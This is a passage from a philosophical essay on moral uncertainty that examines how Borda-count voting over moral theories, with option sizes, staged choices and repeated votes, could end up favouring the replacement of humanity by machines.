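Dividing every option equally finely would restore the original result when the sizes are equal, because the best version of each outcome gains nearly 1/4 and the gains cancel out. This suggests describing human survival in as much detail as replacement. However, if the decision-maker already knows that H, S, P and R are the right groups, she could vote on the best version of each and wouldn't need sizes. If she doesn't know this, it is unclear why each of the four should get an equal size.

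### Whether a better set of sizes could solve it

Nehring studies a family of Borda counts in which options can have different weights, and an option's score is the weighted average of its margins against the others. He proves that if splitting an option also splits its weight, adding clones that tie with each other can't change which outside option wins. This result covers the two ways of flicking the switch.

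He also proves that no system of weights can extend this protection to all clones if the weights change smoothly with the voters' rankings and every option that some voter ranks first has a positive weight. Any fixed set of positive sizes meets both conditions, so adjusting the sizes can't solve the problem completely.

For example, suppose machines could replace humanity either with many small minds or with a few large ones. The decision-maker has these credences:

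- 52% in human-led future > small minds > large minds
- 40% in small minds > large minds > human-led future
- 8% in large minds > small minds > human-led future

If only one kind of machine were possible, the human-led future would win by 52% to 48%. But if the human-led future is given a size of 1/2 and each kind of replacement a size of 1/4, replacement by small minds scores 0.19 and the human-led future only 0.02.

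Nehring doesn't consider this kind of result a mistake. In his view, small minds do much better against large minds than the human-led future does, and this is a legitimate reason to favour small minds. That may be reasonable when the third option is a distinct alternative. It seems weaker here, because how two designs for our successors compare has little bearing on whether we should have successors at all.

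Nehring prefers to weight each option by the share of voters who rank it first or, for moral theories, by the credence in the theories that rank it first. If we draw two theories at random, with probabilities equal to our credences in them, an option's score reflects the chance that the first theory ranks that option above the second theory's favourite.

These weights work well in the four-option case. The crueller versions of replacement get no weight because no theory ranks them first, even if one theory ranks them above the original. The shared future wins with 0.23, against 0.08 for the reserve, about 0 for the human-led future and −0.20 for replacement. Replacement wins only if the total welfare view has more than about 55% of the credence.

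But they don't protect humanity in the example with two kinds of machine, where replacement by small minds wins by 0.046 to 0.019. Strangely, they can also make an option lose because a theory has moved it up its ranking. Suppose the view with 8% is revised to rank small minds above large ones. No theory then ranks large minds first, so their weight drops to zero. Only the contest between small minds and the human-led future counts, and the human-led future wins it by 52% to 48%.

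Nehring proves that every system of this kind can have the same problem if it gives no weight to options that everyone ranks below some other option. He argues that the change can be reasonable, because a new set of rankings can change which comparisons matter. A decision-maker could still struggle to accept that a theory's growing support for an outcome should count against that outcome.

### Where the sizes come from

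MacAskill and colleagues don't say how to determine the sizes. In *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2014), MacAskill calls the idea that options have sizes intuitive, since drinking tea tomorrow takes up more of the space of possibilities than drinking tea left-handed at 3pm tomorrow.

It is easy to agree with him that drinking tea tomorrow is a larger option than drinking it left-handed at 3pm tomorrow, because every way of doing the second is also a way of doing the first. But neither a human-led future nor replacement is part of the other, so we can't use this intuition to judge which is larger.

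Tarsney doubts that any natural measure will work. He objects that the Borda count's results would still depend implausibly on empirical details that have nothing to do with morality. In the trolley case, suppose size reflects the number of ways to do something, and the railway company installs a second switch that works just like the first. Flicking a switch now takes up half the space instead of a third, while doing nothing and pushing the man take up a quarter each. Doing nothing scores 0.15 and flicking a switch scores 0.125, so under the Borda count the bystander should let the five workers die.

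Giving options a size removes the original problem if the two switches share the size that one switch had, but the problem returns if the second switch adds to it. *Interval-Scale Theories and variance voting* says in a footnote that unequal sizes for the three original options would make no difference to the argument. That is true of splitting an option, but the sizes can still change which option wins. For example, flicking the switch beats doing nothing only if pushing the man, which nobody is recommending, takes up more than 2/7 of the space.

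Anyone who wants to assign sizes to options also has to say what makes two options different. Tarsney describes an option as a list of non-moral properties, such as whether the agent believes it would break a promise. He says he has no fully worked-out account of which properties should distinguish one option from another, but he can set the question aside because he is discussing a different problem.

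### What different sizes mean for humanity

The next table shows how much credence the total welfare view needs for replacement to win the four-option case. The three forms of survival share the rest of the space equally, and the other theories keep their relative credences. Each divided outcome has a great many versions, and every theory ranks these versions next to each other and in the same order.

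| Replacement's share of the space | Credence needed if only replacement is divided | Credence needed if all four outcomes are divided |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51.9% | 80.8% |
| 25% | 43.0% | 58.3% |
| 40% | 35.0% | 44.3% |
| 50% | 29.5% | 37.3% |
| 90% | 6.2% | 7.8% |

At the original 35% credence in the total welfare view, replacement can win through crueller versions once it takes up more than 40% of the space. If it takes up half, five versions of equal size are enough for it to win. Describing every outcome in equal detail makes it harder for replacement to win, but it still wins at this credence if it takes up more than about 53% of the space.

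If nobody divides any of the outcomes, the shared future wins at the original credences whatever the sizes are. But the sizes affect how much protection humanity has when the total welfare view has more than half the credence. With equal sizes, replacement wins only if that view has at least 58.3% of the credence. This threshold falls to about 52.4% if the human-led and shared futures each take up 10% of the space, and rises to about 72.2% if they each take up 40%. The welfare view that forbids killing ranks both of these futures between the reserve and replacement, so making them larger widens the gap between the reserve and replacement.

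The simplest measure gives every broad outcome the same size. With four outcomes, replacement gets 25%, which is low enough to protect humanity at the original credences. But someone could just as easily start with two outcomes, survival and extinction, and give each half. The three forms of survival would then get about 17% each, and crueller versions could make replacement win. Both lists treat their outcomes equally, so equal treatment alone doesn't determine which list to use.

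One could also measure size by the number of ways to bring an outcome about. There could be countless designs for machine minds, and countless ways to end humanity, which would make replacement enormous. If it took up 90% of the space, it could win with only about 6% credence in the total welfare view. But a human-led future could also contain countless kinds of people, societies and machines, so replacement isn't obviously larger. The count also depends on what makes one way different from another. If doing something a second later is a different way, slow plans will have more versions than quick ones.

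Measuring physical possibilities doesn't look more promising. If an outcome's size depended on how many arrangements of particles fit it, outcomes without humans might make up nearly all of the total, since living people require very particular arrangements. This measure would favour replacement because humans are physically delicate, which is hardly a moral reason to end humanity.

A measure based on similarity, like the one Procaccia and colleagues use for chatbot answers, would set each option's size by the space around it. MacAskill suggests a similar idea to Muehlhauser, in which political candidates take up different amounts of a left-right spectrum. MacAskill thinks the Schulze method is better for actual elections, partly because it is independent of clones without needing a measure.

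The four futures could lie on a spectrum based on the share of the world's resources that people control. Suppose the reserve covers shares up to 10%, the shared future covers 10% to 90%, and the human-led future covers the rest. Replacement is then a single point at zero and has no size, so crueller versions add nothing to its score. Replacement would win only if credence in the total welfare view were above about 82%.

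But the decision-maker could also compare futures by what kinds of minds they contain. Human-led futures might then be close together, while futures in which humanity is replaced could contain minds as different from each other as they are from ours. Replacement would take up much more of the spectrum, and humanity would lose the extra protection. To choose between the two spectrums, she has to decide which differences matter, and her moral theories already differ on that. On a rights view, for example, it matters who is in control, while a total utilitarian cares how the minds feel.

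Sizes still prevent anyone from changing the result merely by describing one option as two, and they limit how much variants can affect it. But a decision-maker who picks the sizes after seeing the results can get almost any answer she wants. To protect humanity with sizes, she would need to choose them before working out which option would win, and for reasons that don't depend on the result.

### Available or conceivable options

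Like variance voting, the Borda count with sizes has a narrow version, which covers only the options available in a particular decision, and a broad version, which covers every conceivable option. Adding a crueller plan to the list doesn't change any scores under the broad version, because it already includes every such plan. This addresses the worry about who draws up the list.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow version here too, for two reasons. It gives them a principled way to handle what they call infectious incomparability, in which a failure to compare some things spreads to the rest of the decision. It is also more practical, because people can usually list at least roughly what they could do in a given situation, whereas nobody can tell even approximately where an option ranks among all conceivable ones.

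MacAskill and colleagues also respond to two objections that the philosopher Andrew Sepielli made to Lockhart's rule, which matches theories' best and worst values within each decision. Sepielli objects that such a rule can't reflect that a decision matters more under one theory than under another, and that it compares theories inconsistently, treating a gap in one theory as equal to a gap in another in one decision but not in the next. MacAskill and colleagues reply that their rules are a way to decide when there is no real comparison between theories, and that they don't claim to describe one. The narrow version does have another drawback: removing an option that wasn't going to win can change the winner.

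The broad version can let a theory with very little credence decide the choice. In the interview with Muehlhauser, MacAskill imagines having 99% credence in a theory that ranks A above B and 1% in one that ranks B above A. Choosing A seems obviously right, but under the broad version B could win if the two options are very close in the first theory's ranking of all conceivable options and very far apart in the second's. He thinks this amounts to "faking" a measure of how much better one option is than another, which the theories don't supply.

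The same thing could happen in a choice between the reserve and replacement. Suppose theories with 65% of the credence rank the reserve higher and place 2% of all conceivable options between the two. The total welfare view, with 35% of the credence, ranks replacement higher and places 10% of options between them. If we ignore the sizes of the two options themselves, the reserve's advantage is 0.65 × 2 = 1.3 and replacement's is 0.35 × 10 = 3.5, so replacement wins. The narrow version would choose the reserve by 65% to 35%.

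These percentages would depend on which horrors and utopias happen to be conceivable. On a rights view, replacement might be terrible even if few options rank between it and the reserve. Under the broad version, the view's objection to ending humanity would then count as weak because so few options lie between the two.

The broad version of variance voting in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* weights each set of options a person might face by how likely she was to face it before she had any evidence, rather than treating all conceivable options equally. One reason is that, on many moral views, an option's choiceworthiness can depend on what else is available, so an option may not have a single value outside a particular decision.

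Applied to the Borda count, this idea would make an option larger the more likely someone was to face it. Most people never expect to decide whether machines should replace humanity, so for them replacement would have almost no size, and adding crueller versions of it couldn't help it win. But someone whose job was to design humanity's successors might expect to face many versions of that choice. Replacement would then be much larger for her, and she could reach the opposite verdict with the same credences and rankings.

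## Choices made in stages

So far the decision-maker has made her choice in a single vote. But she might shorten the list of options before scoring it, or vote again whenever her views change. The Borda count can then give a different result, even if she applies it correctly every time.

### Discarding an option before the vote

Contraction Consistency is the condition that removing options someone didn't choose should not change her choice. A diner who picks soup over salad and pie should still pick soup if the kitchen runs out of pie.

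The Borda count violates this condition in the two-view case, where replacement wins once a crueller version of it is added to the list. If the decision-maker first removes the crueller version, which is worse than replacement on both views, and scores the other three options again, the human-led future wins, so humanity's survival depends on whether that option is removed before scoring.

MacAskill and colleagues show the same thing with the manager choosing among three job applicants. The young man wins the Borda count, but if the single mother withdraws, the graduate beats him by 60% to 40%. Any rule that picks one winner from this cycle, and goes by majority when only two options are left, has the same problem, because whoever wins would lose to one of the others if the third dropped out. Pairwise majority satisfies the condition whenever one option beats every rival, because that option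 still beats the remaining rivals after any losers are removed.

MacAskill and colleagues aren't sure how serious it is to violate Contraction Consistency. They think it would be reasonable to avoid the violation by scoring each option against every conceivable option, but they think this approach has worse problems. They also doubt the two main reasons for wanting Contraction Consistency. One is that violating it encourages tactical voting, but moral theories can't vote tactically. The other is the money pump, in which someone swaps A for B, B for C, and C for a slightly worse version of A, and so ends up worse off than she began. They cite work by Arif Ahmed arguing that people with such preferences needn't end up worse off in this way. Gustafsson thinks a very modest amount of reasoning backwards from the last choice defeats Ahmed's argument.

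Neither reply helps much with the two-view case, which involves no false rankings or series of trades. In that case, the moral theories give her no basis for deciding whether to tidy the list before or after she votes.

### A plan that is worse on every theory

Gustafsson and Torpman argued that following the most credible theory produces consistent choices over time (*In defence of my favourite theory*, 2014). They said that the main rivals to this approach either are vulnerable to moral versions of the money pump or need a way to compare values across theories. In a 2022 article, Gustafsson found a problem that affects both the approach he defended in 2014 and the Borda count.

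In his example, someone has 50% credence in each of two theories. She is about to read a paper with a strong new argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%, but she doesn't know which. She will then choose between "up" and "down", whose values depend on which theory the paper supports.

| The paper supports | Option | Value on first theory | Value on second theory |
|---|---|---|---|
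| First theory | Up | 5 | 1 |
| First theory | Down | 4 | 4 |
| Second theory | Up | 1 | 5 |
| Second theory | Down | 4 | 4 |

With two options, the Borda count selects the one that the more credible theory prefers. Whichever theory the paper supports, going up scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 and going down scores −0.20, so she goes up.

If the first theory is true, the probability that the paper supports it is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. Always going up is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on the first theory, while always going down is worth 4. The figures for the second theory are the same. She can therefore work out before reading the paper that, if she uses the Borda count, she will follow a plan that is worse on both theories. If the paper raises her credence by ε instead of ten percentage points, always going up is worth 3 + 4ε, which is less than 4 as long as ε is below 25 percentage points.

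The argument doesn't require comparing one theory's units with the other's. It also applies to first-choice voting, pairwise majority and variance voting, since they all follow the more credible theory when there are two options. Maximising expected choiceworthiness avoids the problem if she uses the same exchange rate between the theories throughout. Gustafsson thinks this might make it the best approach even if the exchange rate is arbitrary.

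Gustafsson's argument relies on several premises, including that nobody should follow a plan if another available plan has a higher expected value on every theory. Another premise, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that a choice shouldn't depend on options that are no longer available. The example also seems contrived, because the stakes depend on the paper's contents. Gustafsson removes that feature in a second version, where a separate random event determines which theory the stakes are higher on. With the same ten-point change in credence, the Borda count's plan is worth 5.3 on both theories and always going down is worth 6.

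For the Borda count, the argument's most important premise is that each theory measures how much better one outcome is than another. Without this premise, we can't average 5 and 1 and compare the result with 4, and a purely ordinal theory might not rank the two plans at all. The argument is therefore strongest when theories do measure these differences, but in those cases the Borda count's defenders would use a different rule anyway. The argument still applies if an ordinal theory ranks a safe plan above a risky one.

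A similar loss can occur without any change in credence. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its credence. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that if the parliament makes decisions one at a time, it can end up with a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series.

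For example, suppose three theories each have a third of the credence and vote on three proposals in turn. Each proposal is worth 1 on two of the theories and −3 on the third, which is a different theory each time. Every proposal passes by two to one. Together they are worth 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 on every theory, whereas rejecting all three would have been worth 0.

### Sticking to a plan

The obvious reply is to choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it. *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* allows for this by letting the options be either single acts or plans of action. In Gustafsson's example there are four plans:

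| Plan | Value on first theory | Value on second theory | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always down | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Up only if the paper supports the first theory | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Up only if the paper supports the second theory | 2.8 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Always up | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The winning option is now to go down every time. A Borda count over the eight possible packages of proposals also gives the right answer, which is to reject all three proposals.

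Gustafsson objects that someone who sticks to the plan ignores the moral evidence she has just read. He also sees no reason why the moment she made the plan should have special authority later. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum about a related proposal, he argues that an option the agent could have chosen earlier should not concern her now.

The complaint that she ignores evidence seems too strong. Under two of the four plans, her choice depends on the paper, and she considered both plans before rejecting them. His other complaint is harder to answer, because once she has read the paper, the Borda count favors going up, and her only reason to go down is that she decided to earlier.

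### Repeated votes on extinction

Extinction can't be undone, so if the decision-maker keeps returning to the question, humanity will last only as long as survival beats replacement in every vote.

Suppose each vote has an independent 1% chance of reversing an earlier decision that favoured humanity's survival. Humanity's chance of surviving is then about half after 69 votes and about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example of the same effect. Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, has a 40% chance of surviving each hour that he waits for a delivery. If the delivery is two hours away, his chance of surviving the wait is 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. The paper's planning method evaluates whole policies under moral theories, so it takes the full wait into account.

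The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the argument depends mainly on the assumption that the votes are independent. Repeating a Borda count with the same credences, rankings and options gives the same result. If there were a 1% chance that the decision-maker's views favoured replacement in every vote, and a 99% chance that they favoured it in none, humanity would have a 99% chance of surviving however often she voted.

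If reversals come only from learning about ethics, their probability has an upper limit. Someone who weighs evidence correctly can't expect her credence in a theory to rise or fall on average, because she would then have reason to change it already. In the four-option case, credence in the total welfare view starts at 35%, and replacement wins the Borda count above 58.3% if the other theories keep their relative shares. Let *q* be the chance that her credence ever gets that high. If she stopped learning when it did, her average final credence would be at least *q* × 58.3%. That average has to equal 35%, so *q* is at most 60%.

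Humanity would therefore have at least a 40% chance of surviving any number of votes. Under pairwise majority, where the threshold is 50%, the guaranteed chance is only 30%. Both chances are low, but they don't shrink towards zero with repeated votes, as they would if errors were independent. If an agent draws up a new list of options for each vote, its errors are closer to independent, because any list might include enough crueller versions of replacement to make replacement win.

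Random voting, in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the delegates' votes, would be much worse for humanity's survival. Newberry and Ord tentatively favour it, partly because it gives even large factions a reason to compromise. If nobody compromised in the four-option case, replacement would have a 35% chance in each vote, and humanity would survive five votes only about 12% of the time. They suggest letting the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide, then choosing the option with the most votes. That removes the lottery, but humanity's survival would still depend on the three groups that oppose replacement agreeing on one form of survival.

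### Voting once on whole plans

The decision-maker can avoid repeated votes by choosing a plan for the whole future and sticking to it. She could also make an early choice that binds her, for example by destroying the means of carrying out replacement. Gustafsson's separability objection doesn't apply in that case, because replacement is no longer available. However, a bad list could make replacement win a binding vote, and there would be no later vote to change the result.

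Voting on plans can also bring back the problem of near-duplicates. Suppose that instead of holding 100 votes, she chooses once among 101 plans: replacement at the time of the first vote, the second, and so on, or never. The total welfare view, with 35% of the credence, ranks earlier replacement higher and "never" last. If the other theories rank "never" first and later replacement above earlier, "never" wins by 65.00 points to 64.70 for replacement at the hundredth vote. But if they rank "never" first and earlier replacement above later, because people would suffer from knowing that humanity was doomed, replacement at the first vote wins with 99.35 points.

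The number of plans grows very quickly if plans can respond to events. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) studies a simulated inspector who guards five warehouses, each in one of three conditions. There are 243 possible situations with six actions in each, and so 6²⁴³ plans, a number with 190 digits. Instead of listing every plan, the paper represents each one as a point in a space, based on how often it leads to each action in each situation. A plan's Borda score from one person is the share of the space's volume that the person ranks below it.

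The method could only approximate the Borda winner, but the plan it found treated people fairly evenly. With five people who each cared about a different warehouse, inequality was 0.02 on a scale where 0 is complete equality, compared with 0.44 for the plan that maximised the sum of their rewards. The second plan was less equal partly because some people's rewards used larger numbers. A Borda count over plans is therefore feasible in a small, fully specified world, but a plan for humanity's future would need a model of everything that might happen. Dividing that model's situations or actions differently could also change the volumes.

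Newberry and Ord reach a similar conclusion about their parliament. A single vote on every future decision would remove the inconsistencies, but nobody could work out its result. They recommend using common sense to decide how many decisions to settle in a single vote.

### Ranking "wait and learn more"

Ranking rules can protect the chance to reconsider a decision only if the theories themselves rank reversible options highly. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that philosophers usually treat options as complete possible worlds, whereas an agent's actions also shape the choices it will face later. A theory's ranking of the option of waiting therefore has to account for how later votes are likely to go.

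Suppose a decision-maker has only three options, which are a permanent human-led future, immediate replacement, and waiting for new evidence before choosing between them. The decision-maker has 55% credence in a view that ranks the human-led future first and 45% in one that ranks replacement first. The evidence is equally likely to raise the 55% to 80% or lower it to 30%, and waiting leads to replacement if it falls to 30%. The probability of that is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.55, or about 27%, if the first view is true, and 0.5 × 0.7 ÷ 0.45, or about 78%, if the second is true.

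If we ignore what is lost by delaying, waiting ranks second on both views. In a Borda count it gets 1.00 point and loses to the permanent human-led future, which gets 1.10. The Borda count cannot reflect the good chance that waiting leads to the best outcome on either view. If each view's best outcome is valued at 100 and its worst at 0, variance voting does take that chance into account, and waiting wins by a wide margin.

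Ranking-based voting may be biased against learning. Evidence tends to favour whichever theory is true, so a theory's credence should rise on average if it is true. But a theory that already has a majority gets its first choice without more evidence, and by its own standards waiting only puts that choice at risk. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing*, an essay about bargaining between theories, leaves open whether such bargaining can account for the value of moral information.

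Adding theories can change this. Suppose the decision-maker in the four-option case chooses between permanently committing to a shared future, keeping the question open, and replacing humanity now. The three theories opposed to replacement rank it last. Except where the table shows otherwise, they rank the commitment first, and the total welfare view ranks replacement first and the commitment last.

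| Theory that ranks keeping the question open first | Commit to shared future | Keep question open | Replace now |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Common-sense view | 1.05 | 1.25 | 0.70 |
| Total welfare view | 1.30 | 1.35 | 0.35 |

The common-sense view might favour keeping the question open out of humility about binding future generations. The total welfare view might favour it because more research could show whether the machines would be conscious, and on that view replacement by unconscious machines would be a disaster. If both do, pairwise majority would still settle the question in humanity's favour, as theories with 65% of the credence prefer, but the Borda count would keep it open, and humanity would have to keep winning votes.
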